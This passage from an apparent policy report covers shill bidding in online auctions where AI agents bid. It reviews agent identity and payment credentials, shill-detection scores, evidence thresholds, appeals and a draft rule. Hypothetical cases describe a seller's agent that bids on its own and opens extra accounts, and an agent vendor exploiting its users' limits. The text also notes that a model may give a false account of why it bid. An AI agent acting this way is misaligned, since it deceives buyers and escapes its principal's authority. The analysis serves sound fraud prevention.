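For unusual items and occasional buyers, an English auction is probably the most practical format, because people understand it and can see the price move. The operator should pair it with a free public reserve and restrictions on retracting bids and relisting. Where software bids on thousands of similar lots, a sealed first-price auction that hides the number of bidders makes more sense. Software can shade its bids more easily than people can, and if the number were visible, a seller could easily inflate it by adding accounts. For mass-produced goods such as headphones, whose value sellers already know fairly well, a fixed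 price gives up little revenue and prevents shill bidding because there is no auction.

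## Tie each agent to the person it acts for

No sale format removes every reason to place hidden bids, so the operator still needs to know who is behind each bidder. Take the hidden account that bids $950 for the watch. The operator could require four facts about it:

- whether the bidder is software
- which agent it is
- who its principal is
- whether that principal has a connection to the seller

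An operator can identify a shill only by its connection to the seller. An honest collector's agent and the seller's hidden agent may be copies of the same software product. The principal's name reveals this connection if it is the seller's own, but "R. Jones" is little help to an operator that doesn't know Jones is the seller's brother-in-law. The operator also needs to know who the seller is so that it can compare the names.

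### What the law already requires

Bot disclosure laws address whether a bidder is software, not whom it acts for. California's law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive someone in California into a purchase or sale while misleading them about whether it is a bot. The law covers only websites with at least 10 million US visitors a month, and anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The watch seller could therefore comply by labeling the hidden bidder as a bot, and still deceive the buyer about whose bot it is.

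In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with one, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not this one. An agent that sends a bid to an auction site's software may not be interacting directly with a person. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also points out that someone who is notified may still not know which AI system the notice refers to.

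Other laws require marketplaces to check the names of sellers but not buyers. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers sellers who make at least 200 sales of new or unused goods worth at least $5,000 in total within a year. The marketplace must collect and verify their bank, tax and contact details. Sellers with annual revenue of $20,000 or more on the site must also disclose their name and address to buyers.

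Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act has applied since February 2024. It requires a marketplace to obtain a business's contact details, payment account details, any trade register number and a copy of an identity document, and to make its best efforts to check them, before letting the business sell to consumers. Small marketplaces are mostly exempt.

Under these laws, an operator will know who its larger sellers are, but the comparison also needs bidders' identities, which neither law requires it to collect. Neither law covers a private seller with one used watch. The INFORM Act also bars marketplaces from using data collected solely to comply with it for any other purpose, unless the law requires it. An operator that wants to compare sellers' bank accounts with bidders' cards should therefore also collect those details under its own anti-fraud terms.

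### Agent IDs

Chan and colleagues propose that the company running an agent issue an ID for each running copy, roughly one user's session. The ID contains a unique identifier and can link to documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. The agent sends the ID with each request to a website. The company digitally signs the ID so the site can detect forgeries, and a further check ties the ID to the agent's messages so another agent can't copy it.

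The links between agents could help in arrangement B, where the seller's agent decides on its own to bid. Suppose it creates three more agents, and each opens a bidding account. If the companies running them issue linked IDs, the operator or an investigator could follow the links back to the seller's agent. Chan and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case involving scam phone calls, and concede that investigators might get the same answer from internet addresses, though more slowly. The links are also easy to break, since a user can copy the text of one session into a new one by hand. In arrangement A, the seller can start a separate agent for the bidding, leaving no link to follow.

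In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues describe identifiers that would link each action to the agent's user as well as to its developer and the company running it. An identifier would show whom the agent acts for, though the market operator would still have to find that person's connection to the seller. The identifier doesn't have to include the user's name, and the paper suggests that sometimes only government authorities should see it. The paper leaves open how people who run agents on their own computers would get identifiers.

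In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat identifying the principal as a separate task, which they call identity binding. Someone first checks who a person or company is, then links that identity to the agent or its actions. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone needs to take legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

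An intermediary could be especially useful to an auction site if it checked both sellers and bidders. The site could find out whether a seller's account and a bidder's account belong to the same person without learning either name. But this works only if both accounts use the same intermediary or if the intermediaries can compare records. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which may mean nothing outside one provider's system, from global ones. A seller who registered with two providers could have two local identifiers that the site can't connect.

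### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that lets a website recognize an agent by its digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops such standards, describes how it works. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the address in them. The website fetches the public key from that address to check the signature, and can store a copy for later visits.

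A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request, but not who operates the agent or whether the agent is honest. No outside body has to approve the operator, and according to the draft, "Nothing stops an Agent from abandoning a URL and standing up another one". An operator can therefore redeploy an agent as easily as before. The protocol is meant for honest agents whose operators want websites to recognize them.

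It also would not show whether two agents have the same controller. A seller could run two agents from two addresses, while thousands of unrelated customers of one vendor might share an address. The August version of Meunier and Major's draft prohibits tying a signing key to a specific person, to protect privacy.

Signatures can still provide useful evidence if the operator sets their terms carefully. By default, a signature doesn't cover the content of a request, so someone who intercepted the signature could attach it to a different bid until it expired, which might be up to 24 hours later. An auction site should require the signature to cover the amount and the lot. The site could then show which operator's key signed a disputed $950 bid.

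### Payment credentials

Payment schemes come closer to identifying the person an agent acts for, because somebody has to pay. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, but Visa decides which agents to trust. According to VentureBeat, an agent first goes through Visa's vetting program and receives its own signing key. When it visits a shop's website, it signs its requests and states whether it is there to browse or buy. The shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry.

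With the consumer's consent, the agent can also pass on an email address, a phone number or a Payment Account Reference, which is a code that identifies a card account without revealing the card number. If the hidden bidder and the seller's main account had the same reference, the operator would have strong evidence of a link. A seller can avoid this by using a relative's card. Visa's approval of an agent doesn't prevent shill bidding, because a reliable agent can still carry out a seller's order to bid.

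The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, relies on signed permissions called mandates. If the agent will complete a purchase alone, the user first signs open mandates that set out what to buy, the budget and the allowed payment methods. Before signing, the user sees the terms on a trusted surface, a screen designed to get informed consent. Once the agent finds something suitable, closed mandates record the exact purchase and amount. The shop checks the purchase, and the companies handling the payment check the payment mandate.

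In UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, the key that signs a mandate can belong to the platform that runs the agent or be tied to the user's own payment credential. A key tied to the user's credential is better evidence of who the principal is. PayPal says that AP2 currently relies on signed mandates and lists of approved participants to establish trust. Mao and colleagues report that AP2 had no widely adopted implementation as of early 2026.

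A mandate proves that the user authorized the agent to spend money. In arrangement A, the seller has authorized the agent to spend up to $950, so the mandate would be genuine.

Both schemes also apply too late, because they are designed for purchases and a successful shill loses the auction and never reaches the checkout. An auction site would have to demand payment details before the first bid. With AP2 it could require an open mandate then, but the mandate contains the buyer's budget. An operator that processes its own payments might therefore learn every buyer's limit, which is what lets the vendor in arrangement C push up the price.

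### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential shows that a real person is behind an account without revealing who. The issuer, which might be a government or a company, checks that each applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential. In the usual design, the credential gives its holder one pseudonym per website, and different websites can't link the holder's pseudonyms to each other.

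If an auction site required one for both selling and bidding, the watch seller's two accounts would have the same pseudonym. The site could reject the hidden account's bids without learning the seller's name. A ban would also last, because restarting the agent wouldn't give the seller a new pseudonym. This comes close to the irreplaceable pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick suggested in 2001.

The one-per-person limit is only as reliable as the organizations that issue the credentials. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, one person could have five pseudonyms. People can also lend or sell their credentials. And the limit applies to people, so companies that bid would need a separate check.

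The table compares what an auction site would get from each scheme.

| Scheme | Who issues the credential | What it proves | Who sees it | Would it reveal a shared controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | The company running the agent | Which copy of the agent acted | Websites the agent uses, possibly without the user's name | Only if the IDs are linked or the company names the user |
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator, for itself | That the holder of a published key signed the request | Any website the agent visits | No |
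| Visa's protocol | Visa, after vetting the agent | That Visa approved the agent and the user authorized it | The shop or its web provider | Sometimes, through a shared card, email or phone number |
| AP2 | The user, or a platform acting for the user | That the user authorized the purchase | The shop and payment companies, each in part | Sometimes, through a shared payment account |
| Personhood credential | A government or other issuer | That one distinct person is behind the account | The website, as a pseudonym | Yes, if the seller uses the same credential for both accounts |

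Arrangement C needs a different check because its bidders are real customers with no connection to the seller. The vendor is the one connected to the seller, so the operator needs to know which agent each side uses. Agent IDs or signed requests could show that the same vendor's software is working for the seller and two of the bidders. The operator would then know whose records to examine, though the overlap alone would not prove disloyalty.

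### Arrangement A at the gate

Suppose a marketplace adopts most of these checks. Agents must identify themselves and sign their bids. Every seller and every person an agent bids for must show an identity document, which the marketplace compares with those of its other users. The watch seller now wants an agent to bid up to $950.

If the seller opens the bidding account in their own name, the marketplace matches the account to the seller before the agent places a bid. Labeling the agent as software and signing its bids don't affect this match.

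The seller might next hide the software by running the agent through an ordinary browser and sending no signature, as most human visitors do. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is human, automated or evading anything. If the marketplace checks only the principals of declared agents, the seller can avoid the check by not declaring the agent. The marketplace therefore has to check the identity of every bidder, including people who have never used an agent.

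A seller can get around even that by using a nominee (someone who lends their name). The seller asks a friend to open an account with a real passport and card, then gives the agent the password. The marketplace then has genuine documents but records the friend as the principal. It may still catch careless sellers, for example if the friend's account shares the seller's phone number or card.

A seller can also hide behind a shell company if the marketplace asks only for a registration certificate. Asking who owns the company helps, but the answer may be hard to check. UK companies must publicly name anyone who holds more than 25 percent of their shares. In the US, the Treasury exempted companies formed there from reporting their owners to it in March 2025. The seller can also have a friend own the company.

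Even so, nominees cost more than accounts opened for $2 each. The dealer with 100 lots and a total gain of $3,000 would pay $200 to open a new account for every lot. If each nominee wanted $50, a new one for every lot would cost $5,000, and the scheme would lose money even if nobody got caught. The dealer could instead hire ten nominees for $500 and use each on ten lots, but the marketplace would then have a record of ten people who each keep bidding on the same dealer's goods.

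Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an ID, because the borrower could damage the ID's reputation. If a marketplace permanently bans a nominee, the seller can't replace that person by restarting software, and the nominee can also testify against the seller. Shill bidding can continue despite identity checks, but a person is again at risk, which is the situation the older penalties were designed for.

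### What the checks cost

Honest bidders have to hand over their identity documents too. Chan and colleagues warn that stolen identity records could endanger people's safety, and that less anonymity can discourage people from whistleblowing or expressing unusual opinions. Bidding on a watch involves little free expression, but a list of people who can pay $1,000 for one, with their home addresses, would be useful to burglars. A marketplace can reduce this danger by having a specialist firm check the documents and storing only the result and a code for spotting duplicates.

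Checks also put off bidders, which hurts sellers. In the earlier example with three buyers and a $600 reserve, an auction brought in $637.50 on average. If each buyer had a 5 percent chance of giving up at the identity check, the average would fall to about $616, a loss of $21 per lot.

A shill bid on the original watch costs the buyer $150 when it works. If it works 56 percent of the time and shills bid on 22 percent of lots, as in the eBay Motors sample, the average cost to buyers is about $18 per lot. On these rough numbers, checking everyone would cost sellers slightly more than it saved buyers, even if it stopped every shill. Some of the sellers' loss would go to the remaining buyers as lower prices, but checking everyone would still not be worthwhile in a market where shills are rarer.

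A bidding limit avoids much of this burden. The marketplace could let unverified accounts bid up to $200 and ask for documents above that. Someone buying a phone case wouldn't need to show a passport, and the hidden account couldn't bid the $800 at which it becomes useful. Shills could still bid on cheap lots, but they have less to gain there.

Small sellers and independent developers could suffer most if the marketplace accepts only one kind of credential. VentureBeat reports that Visa didn't detail its criteria for approving agents or say whether it charges for approval. A person who runs free software at home may have no company to vouch for their agent. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for such users, modeled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. If the marketplace itself verifies whom each agent acts for, it has less need to restrict which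 agents people use.

### Who should see the bidder's identity

A marketplace could publish every bidder's name so that buyers could look for connections to the seller themselves. A collector might recognize the seller's business partner when the marketplace's software would not. But public names also help buyers who have agreed not to compete, since each can see whether the others are keeping to the deal. They also help fraudsters contact losing bidders with fake offers, which is one reason eBay began hiding bidders' usernames on expensive items around 2007. Critics complained that hiding usernames made shill bidding harder to spot.

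If only the operator knows the names, bidders keep their privacy, and the operator can compare details that nobody would want published, such as card numbers. But buyers must then rely on a company that earns higher fees when prices rise. An outside auditor could check, for a sample of sales, whether the operator acted on the matches it found.

Disclosing only that a bidder is software could make buyers wrongly suspect every agent. A "verified bidder" badge could make them wrongly trust those that have it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Sellers who use nominees would be especially keen to get a badge.

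It is better if only the operator knows each principal and bidders see a label on any bid openly made for the seller, as in arrangement D. In open auctions, the operator could also give each bidder a pseudonym that stays the same across one seller's lots. Buyers could then notice that the same bidder keeps bidding on that seller's watches and never wins, without learning who that bidder is. In a sealed auction that hides the number of bidders, the operator should keep these pseudonyms secret until the sale is over. Even then, publishing them would show buyers how much competition to expect next time.

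## Detect hidden bids and prove the link

A seller can get a hidden bidder past an identity check by borrowing a friend's passport. The operator then has to detect that bidder from the account's behavior. It can do this in four steps: score bidding patterns, look for signs of shared control, investigate the strongest cases, and decide what to do about them.

### Scoring how an account bids

Jarrod Trevathan and Wayne Read, of James Cook University in Australia, designed a shill score that later researchers have built on. Trevathan (2007) gives the formulas. The score is ten times the weighted average of six ratings, each from 0 to 1, of a bidder's habits across one seller's auctions. It assumes that a shill wants to push up the price, lose the auction, and leave real buyers time to respond.

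Suppose a dealer has auctioned 20 watches, and one account bid on 12 of them and won none.

| Habit | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins and loses a large share of the seller's auctions | 9 | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| Loses often and rarely wins | 5 | 0.92 | 4.58 |
| Bids often | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Replies quickly to rival bids | 2 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Raises by small amounts | 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
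| Starts early in the auction | 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Total | 22 | | 15.78 |

The first rating is 12/20. The second is 1 − 5(w + 0.2)/l, where w is the number of wins and l the number of losses, and any negative result counts as zero. The last four ratings are invented. The account's score is 10 × 15.78/22, or about 7.2. A collector who bid the same way but won three of the 12 watches would score 4.5.

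It is hard to say whether a score of 7.2 is high enough to worry about. In ten test auctions with play money, Trevathan played the shill himself, knowing exactly what the score measured, and scored 9.16. The nearest honest bidder scored 6.46. In ten more auctions, where nobody tried to drive up the price beyond a few opening bids, one bidder still scored 6.28. On real eBay sales of handheld computers, one account that had entered eight of a seller's ten auctions and won none scored 7.16. Trevathan and Read found it suspicious but couldn't find out whether it was a shill. They had asked several auction sites for confirmed or suspected cases, but most were reluctant to share any.

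The rating with the most weight is flawed because it measures how many of the seller's auctions the bidder joined, but not how many other sellers the bidder deals with. Suppose an honest bargain hunter has an agent bid up to $700 on every watch on the site. The agent bids on all 20 of the dealer's watches and never wins. If its last four ratings match those in the table, the agent scores 8.9, well above the suspicious account. An operator could correct this by also measuring the share of an account's bids that go to one seller, which would be tiny for the bargain hunter.

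The score also relies on the seller's past auctions. When a seller has held three or fewer, Trevathan and Read drop the first two ratings, which carry 14 of the 22 points of weight. The score is therefore based on little evidence when a private seller is selling a single watch.

Some shills also don't fit the profile. *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment by Grether and colleagues on a used-car auction site. By changing the minimum raise, the experimenters identified seven bidders in Texas who were very likely shills. These bidders usually made large raises, apparently to make the auction more exciting.

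### How common shill bids are

Engelberg and Williams (2009), in *eBay's proxy bidding*, estimated that sellers or their accomplices placed 1.39 percent of all eBay bids using one strategy, in which the hidden bidder finds the real buyer's limit and stops there. This figure leaves out every other kind of shill bid, and because it counts bids, it is weak evidence of what share of bidders are shills. Engelberg and Williams also tried the strategy themselves on 30 pairs of Chicago Cubs tickets, shilling one listing in each pair. The average price of the tickets that sold was $76.65 with shilling and $73.79 without, a difference of about 4 percent.

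The best-known figures for shill bidding, 9 percent of bidders and 22 percent of listings, come from Chen and colleagues' study of Toyotas on eBay Motors between June 2008 and March 2009. Most bidders' names showed only the first and last characters, so the researchers used feedback ratings and bidding habits to guess which bids came from the same person. They identified 81 percent correctly when they tested this method on bidders whose full names were visible.

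They then measured seven habits for each bidder. Six were much like Trevathan and Read's, and the seventh was based on when the bidder stopped bidding. They combined the seven into three summary measures and used a statistical model to sort bidders into four groups on each measure. They counted a bidder as a shill if the bidder was in the most suspicious group on at least two of the three measures.

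Nobody had confirmed that any of these people was a shill. Sorting bidders into four groups will always produce a most suspicious group, even in a market with no shills. The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. If the researchers had required all three measures, they would have labeled nobody a shill, because nobody was in the most suspicious group on both of the first two. The listings figure is also sensitive to errors, since one mislabeled bidder is enough to mark a whole listing. It seems safest to read the 9 percent as the share of bidders who behaved roughly as researchers expect shills to behave, in sales of one make of car almost two decades ago.

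Other studies don't settle how common shills are. Chen and colleagues list four that used machine learning and put the share of shills at 5 to 26 percent. Their own estimate, 22 percent of listings, is close to the 20 percent another team found in a sample of 186 auctions. But both teams defined shills by their behavior, so the agreement is only weak evidence that either estimate is right.

Operators have better data but publish little of it. In July 2026 the live-auction app Whatnot announced that shill bidding activity had fallen by nearly 80 percent in six months. Morton points out that Whatnot gave no totals and didn't say whether it was counting bids, auctions, accounts or sellers. Whatnot had also started using five times as many signals to spot suspicious activity, so the way it measured shill bidding may have changed during the same period.

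User reports of shill bidding fell by only 45 percent. If both figures cover the same six months, reports per unit of measured activity almost tripled. Outsiders can't tell whether users are reporting honest rivals or noticing shills that Whatnot's system misses.

An operator can get more reliable labels by thoroughly investigating a random sample of bidders, including some with low scores. This is expensive because if 1 percent of bidders are shills, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten shills. The operator can also run test auctions with its own shills. Trevathan did this with bottles of wine and collectors' playing cards, and reimbursed everyone who overpaid. The bidders in these tests should be volunteers who know that some of the other bidders may be fake, because otherwise the operator would be shill bidding against its own customers.

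### Why most flagged bidders may be honest

Suppose a test catches 80 percent of shills and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest bidders. The chance that a flagged bidder is a shill depends on how common shills are. The table shows the results for 10,000 bidders.

| | If 9% are shills | If 1% are shills |
|---|---|---|
| Shills in the market | 900 | 100 |
| Shills the test flags | 720 | 80 |
| Honest bidders the test flags | 455 | 495 |
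| Share of flagged bidders who are shills | 61% | 14% |

In the second market, an operator that suspended everyone the test flagged would suspend about six honest customers for every shill. The published estimates are so uncertain that an operator may not know which market it is in.

This is a strong objection to punishing people on a score alone. *Shill Bidding Prevention in Decentralized Auctions Using Smart Contracts* proposes charging bidders a penalty that rises with a score based on nine patterns. The software deducts the penalty from a bidder's refund when somebody outbids them. In simulations, honest bidders paid little. But according to the study, the patterns aren't always reliable and nobody can identify shill bidding with certainty. Trevathan and Read wanted bidders to see one another's scores so they could avoid suspicious auctions. If only 14 percent of high scorers were shills,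 the site would mostly cast suspicion on honest people.

A second, independent check makes it much more likely that a flagged bidder is a shill. Suppose the operator also looks for a payment card or device that the bidder shares with the seller, and finds one for half of the shills but only 1 percent of honest bidders. In the market with 1 percent shills, 40 shills and about five honest bidders would fail both tests, so a bidder who failed both would be a shill about 89 percent of the time. The other 60 of the 100 shills would pass at least one test, but the operator can keep watching accounts that fail only one.

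The 89 percent figure assumes that honest bidders who fail the first test are no more likely than other honest bidders to fail the second. A seller's roommate who loves watches might well fail both, because living together explains the shared device and perhaps the interest in that seller's lots.

### Looking for shared control

Whatnot's investigators examine relationships between accounts, device information, bidding patterns and suspicious cancellations. Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Trevathan, Aitkenhead and colleagues (2018) note in *Detecting Multiple Seller Collusive Shill Bidding* that people who bid from the same internet address may just be in the same café or sharing a computer. A shill could also fake an address to frame somebody else. An account with no feedback may belong to a newcomer, and a group that keeps bidding on one seller's goods may simply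 trust that seller.

An operator should also score groups of accounts. Trevathan and Read (2007), in *Investigating Shill Bidding Behaviour Involving Colluding Bidders*, explain that when several accounts share the shill bidding, each one looks more like an ordinary bidder, so they add a separate collusion score for the group. Because checking whether suspects live near one another means searching people's registration records, they suggest doing it only after the bidding gives strong grounds for suspicion.

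The same problem arises when one person runs several seller accounts. Trevathan and colleagues link sellers who have an unusually large number of auctions in common with the same bidder. In their example, a bidder has joined 40 auctions by one seller and 30 by another, but only three by a third and two by a fourth, so they link the first two sellers. They then score the bidder separately with each linked seller, leaving the share of auctions joined out of the score, and treat consistently high scores as evidence that the sellers are working together. So far they have tested the method only on simulated auctions.

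Some cases reached court without these methods. Investigators noticed the 2001 eBay art ring because of a misdescribed painting and unrealistically high bids. A British man fined £5,000 in 2010 had bid on his own minibus from a second account and had also wound back its mileage. Trevathan and colleagues question whether anyone would have caught these sellers if they had only placed shill bids.

### What AI agents change

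Shill scores work partly because someone who shills repeatedly tends to do it the same way each time. But one controller's agents can bid differently on each account, so bidding patterns alone will probably catch fewer shills. Records of payment and control then matter more, as do checks on who each agent acts for.

Two honest bidders who don't know each other may bid on similar lots, reply equally fast and raise by the same amounts because they use the same shopping agent. An operator that looks for accounts with matching habits could mistake them for one person. Before treating a similarity as evidence, the operator should check how often it appears among unrelated customers who use the same agent.

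Agents also make parts of the score unreliable, because Trevathan and Read rate a bidder's speed against the fastest and slowest bidders in the same auction. If three agents reply in an average of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 seconds, they get ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0, although the differences are meaningless. Ratings based on the size of raises can have the same problem. An operator with many agents on its site would need to use fixed thresholds or drop these ratings.

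If such effects raised the share of honest bidders the test flags from 5 to 10 percent, only about 7 percent of flagged bidders would be shills in the market where 1 percent of bidders are shills. The second check might also become less accurate if it counted a shared hosting company as a link, since thousands of honest agents may run on one company's servers.

However, an agent can leave better proof than a human shill. Suppose its log records an instruction to bid $950 on the watch at 14:03:07, and the marketplace received that bid from the hidden account a second later. This match ties the account to the agent far more firmly than a bidding pattern could. The prompt may show what the seller asked for. Billing and hosting records may show who paid for the agent, and bank records may show who funded the bidding account.

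Each record has limits. A paid invoice shows who bought the service, but somebody else may have used it. An agent's explanation of why it bid is poor evidence, because a model can generate a plausible reason that doesn't match what it did. Companies may delete logs after a few weeks, so an investigator should ask them early to keep the relevant ones.

### From a flag to a decision

In the watch example, suppose a hidden account bid up to $950. The seller has no other auctions, so a score based on past sales doesn't help. The investigator finds that the account is two days old and that someone signed in to it and to the seller's account on the same tablet. These facts are a reason to ask questions, but the seller and the bidder might share a home. The investigator then learns from bank records that the seller sent the bidder $50 the day before the auction, and neither of them can explain the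 payment. If the seller's agent also logged the bid, the operator has strong evidence of a hidden link.

User reports can start an investigation like this one. The *Auction Integrity Policy* of Alt, a marketplace for collectors, asks people to send the account names, links to the auctions or bids, a timeline and any patterns they noticed. These details are easier to check than a general complaint that the price seemed too high.

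The evidence the operator needs depends on what it plans to do.

| Decision | What somebody has to show | Evidence that would usually be enough | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account for a few days | Good reason to suspect a hidden link | A suspicious pattern plus a separate sign, such as a shared payment card | A high score alone |
| Cancel a sale or refund the buyer | The bid was probably the seller's | Payment records, agent logs or an admission that connects the account to the seller | Two agents that bid alike |
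| Prosecute | Beyond reasonable doubt, that a particular person meant to deceive | Instructions, messages or testimony, with records of who controlled the account | Proof of the link without proof of intent |

In a market where 9 percent of bidders are shills, a flag from the test above is right 61 percent of the time. That figure applies equally to every flagged bidder, including the 39 percent who are honest, so the operator also needs evidence about the particular account to show that a bid was "probably" the seller's. For a prosecution, it should also keep the original files and record how and when it got them, so that nobody can plausibly claim it altered them.

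When to act is less clear. *A Real-Time Detection Algorithm for Identifying Shill Bidders in Multiple Online Auctions* (2018) argues for catching shills while the auction is running, because by the time it ends they will already have cheated the honest bidders. Trevathan and colleagues reply that one auction doesn't provide enough information. If the operator handles payments, it can let a suspicious auction finish and hold the seller's money for a few days while it investigates. If it proved the link, it could then return $150 to the watch buyer. Cancelling live bids makes more sense when the operator already has firm evidence, such as a record that the seller's card paid to open the bidder's account.

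### The accused bidder's appeal

Appeals can reveal many mistakes. Whatnot's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers EU enforcement in 2025 for all kinds of violation, not just shill bidding. Users filed 5,437 appeals, and Whatnot granted 2,304 (42 percent). In 61 percent of the successful appeals, the user had shown that the account was authentic.

Whatnot overturned 1.5 percent of its roughly 151,000 actions. This rate is a poor guide to how often it was wrong, because fewer than 4 percent of the actions led to an appeal. Many of the accounts that did not appeal may have belonged to bots and scammers, who had little reason to, but some honest users may have given up and left.

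A bidder who loses an account over suspected shill bidding should be told which lots the case concerns and what connects the bidder to the seller. Whatnot reasonably keeps its detection methods secret so that cheats can't work around them, but an operator can tell a bidder "your account shares a payment card with the seller of these two watches" without revealing how its detection score works. The bidder can then explain that the seller is a roommate, or that a thief used the card. On eBay, the roommate explanation might clear the bidder of deception but not of breaking the rules, because a seller's roommates can't bid on the seller's items at all.

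Someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal and be able to see the evidence as well as the score. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms of any size to give reasons for a suspension. All but small platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months, and can't decide them by automated means alone. A bidder who wins the appeal should get the account back with its history intact. The operator should also record the case as a false alarm, since confirmed mistakes are among the few cases whose true label it will know.

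The buyer who may have overpaid needs information too. According to Whatnot's *Reporting & Help*, the company doesn't tell people what action it has taken against an account they reported, to protect that user's privacy. Under such a policy, a buyer might never learn that the operator had confirmed the shill bids, and so might never claim a refund. An operator can avoid this by telling the buyer that someone on the seller's side bid on their lot and what refund they can claim, without naming the bidder.

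## Draft the rule and set the penalties

An operator can refund a buyer or hear a bidder's appeal fairly only if its rule defines the violation. The operator's main options are to ban all bidding by sellers, allow sellers to bid if they announce it, admit only registered agents, or let people use any agent and hold the principal responsible for whatever the agent does.

### Four kinds of rule

eBay uses a ban. Once eBay has linked a bidder to the seller, it has nothing else to prove. Honest sellers lose little if they can set a reserve price for free, because a reserve protects them about as well as an open bid would. But a ban does nothing to find hidden bidders, and it outlaws even the open agent in arrangement D.

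American and British auction law let sellers bid if they give notice, and Australian states have detailed rules for this in property auctions. In New South Wales, the auctioneer may make one bid for the seller, but must announce this right beforehand and call the bid a "vendor's bid", according to the NSW Government's *Auctions*. Bidders must register with proof of identity, and an auctioneer who takes a bid from an unregistered person risks a fine of up to A$11,000. The auctioneer treats bidders as buying for themselves unless they produce a written authority from someone else. Dummy bids are illegal, according to the NSW Government's *Residential and rural property auctions*. In Queensland, the seller can bid only up to the reserve price and must then accept the highest bid, according to the Queensland Office of Fair Trading's *Auctioning a property*.

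These rules give honest sellers a lawful way to defend a price, but a seller's friend can still register with a genuine driver's license and secretly bid for the seller.

Several researchers favor registration. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that every agent that makes contracts be registered to an identified person or company, who would be legally accountable for all its actions. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents to act in public only through registered companies. They doubt that voluntary checks would be enough, because these work only where people can choose whom they deal with. This is a good argument for requiring registration in auctions, where buyers can choose the seller but not rival bidders.

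Neither proposal was written with shill bidding in mind. Reid and colleagues also recommend tying agents to visible principals, but their study doesn't cover principals who break the agreed rules, as a shill's principal does. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that no current standard stops one operator from running many agents that look independent. A dishonest seller can also skip registration and run the agent through an ordinary browser. Registration might also shut out honest buyers who run their own software. That would work against the model rules announced in the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), which are meant to give consumers a legal framework for using digital assistants.

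The UK's Competition and Markets Authority comes close to strict responsibility. Under its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The guidance covers tasks such as refunds and marketing, not bidding.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) compares three sources of compensation for harm by agents: the person who created or runs the agent, an insurer, or money the agent has put up. It recommends starting with the first and gradually moving to the others. It objects to the first because people who bear full liability will control their agents tightly, but a marketplace operator would want that from a seller whose agent can bid. Insurance suits shill bidding less well, because insurers generally don't cover deliberate fraud.

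Under strict responsibility, the operator still has to find the principal, and a careful seller could be labeled a cheat. The model rule below therefore allows announced bids, makes sellers strictly responsible for refunds, and reserves harsher penalties for those at fault. It doesn't require agents to register, because dishonest sellers wouldn't register theirs and honest buyers' agents do no harm.

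### A model rule

These eight clauses illustrate a rule for an online auction site. No operator or regulator has adopted them, and a real rule would need a lawyer's review.

> 1. Conduct. Nobody may bid, make an offer or buy for a seller on that seller's own listing, in person or through software, unless clause 3 allows it. The operator may not use an undisclosed method to raise a price after bidding.

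The words "offer or purchase" extend the rule to fixed-price and negotiated sales, which auction law doesn't cover. The clause doesn't require intent, so a seller can't avoid liability by arguing that software has none. The second sentence deals with soft reserves.

> 2. **Connection to the seller.** A bid is for the seller if the seller controls the bidder, funds the bid or has promised that the bidder will not have to pay in full. The operator presumes this if the bidder and seller share a payment account or the same person signs in to both of their user accounts. The bidder can rebut the presumption.

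This is mostly Kershen's test, with a presumption like the one FINRA uses for related algorithms. It covers a friend who registers with a genuine passport but bids with the seller's money. It is narrower than eBay's policy because it lets a roommate who really wants the watch bid on it and pay for it. An operator with few investigators may prefer to ban roommates too, because that leaves less to argue about.

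> 3. Notice. A seller may bid through one account if the listing states the seller's maximum bid and each of the seller's bids is labeled. If the seller's bid is the highest at the end, the lot is unsold.

The stated limit works like Queensland's reserve. Allowing only one account prevents three labeled agents from faking a contest by bidding against each other, and treating the lot as unsold prevents the seller from creating a false sale record. Similarly, in New South Wales, if a property fails to sell after a final vendor bid, a property agent who advertises the amount of that bid must make clear that it was the vendor's.

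> 4. The principal's responsibility. A bid by a seller's agent is the seller's bid, even if the seller did not order it or know about it. This includes bids from accounts the agent opened.

*An Economy of AI Agents* notes that principals are usually liable only for what their agents had real or apparent authority to do. Without this clause, the seller in arrangement B could argue that the agent had no authority to cheat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an AI agent can't owe anyone a duty, so the law has to place it on somebody else, such as whoever deployed the agent. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, so operators in the EU have a reason to settle liability in their own terms.

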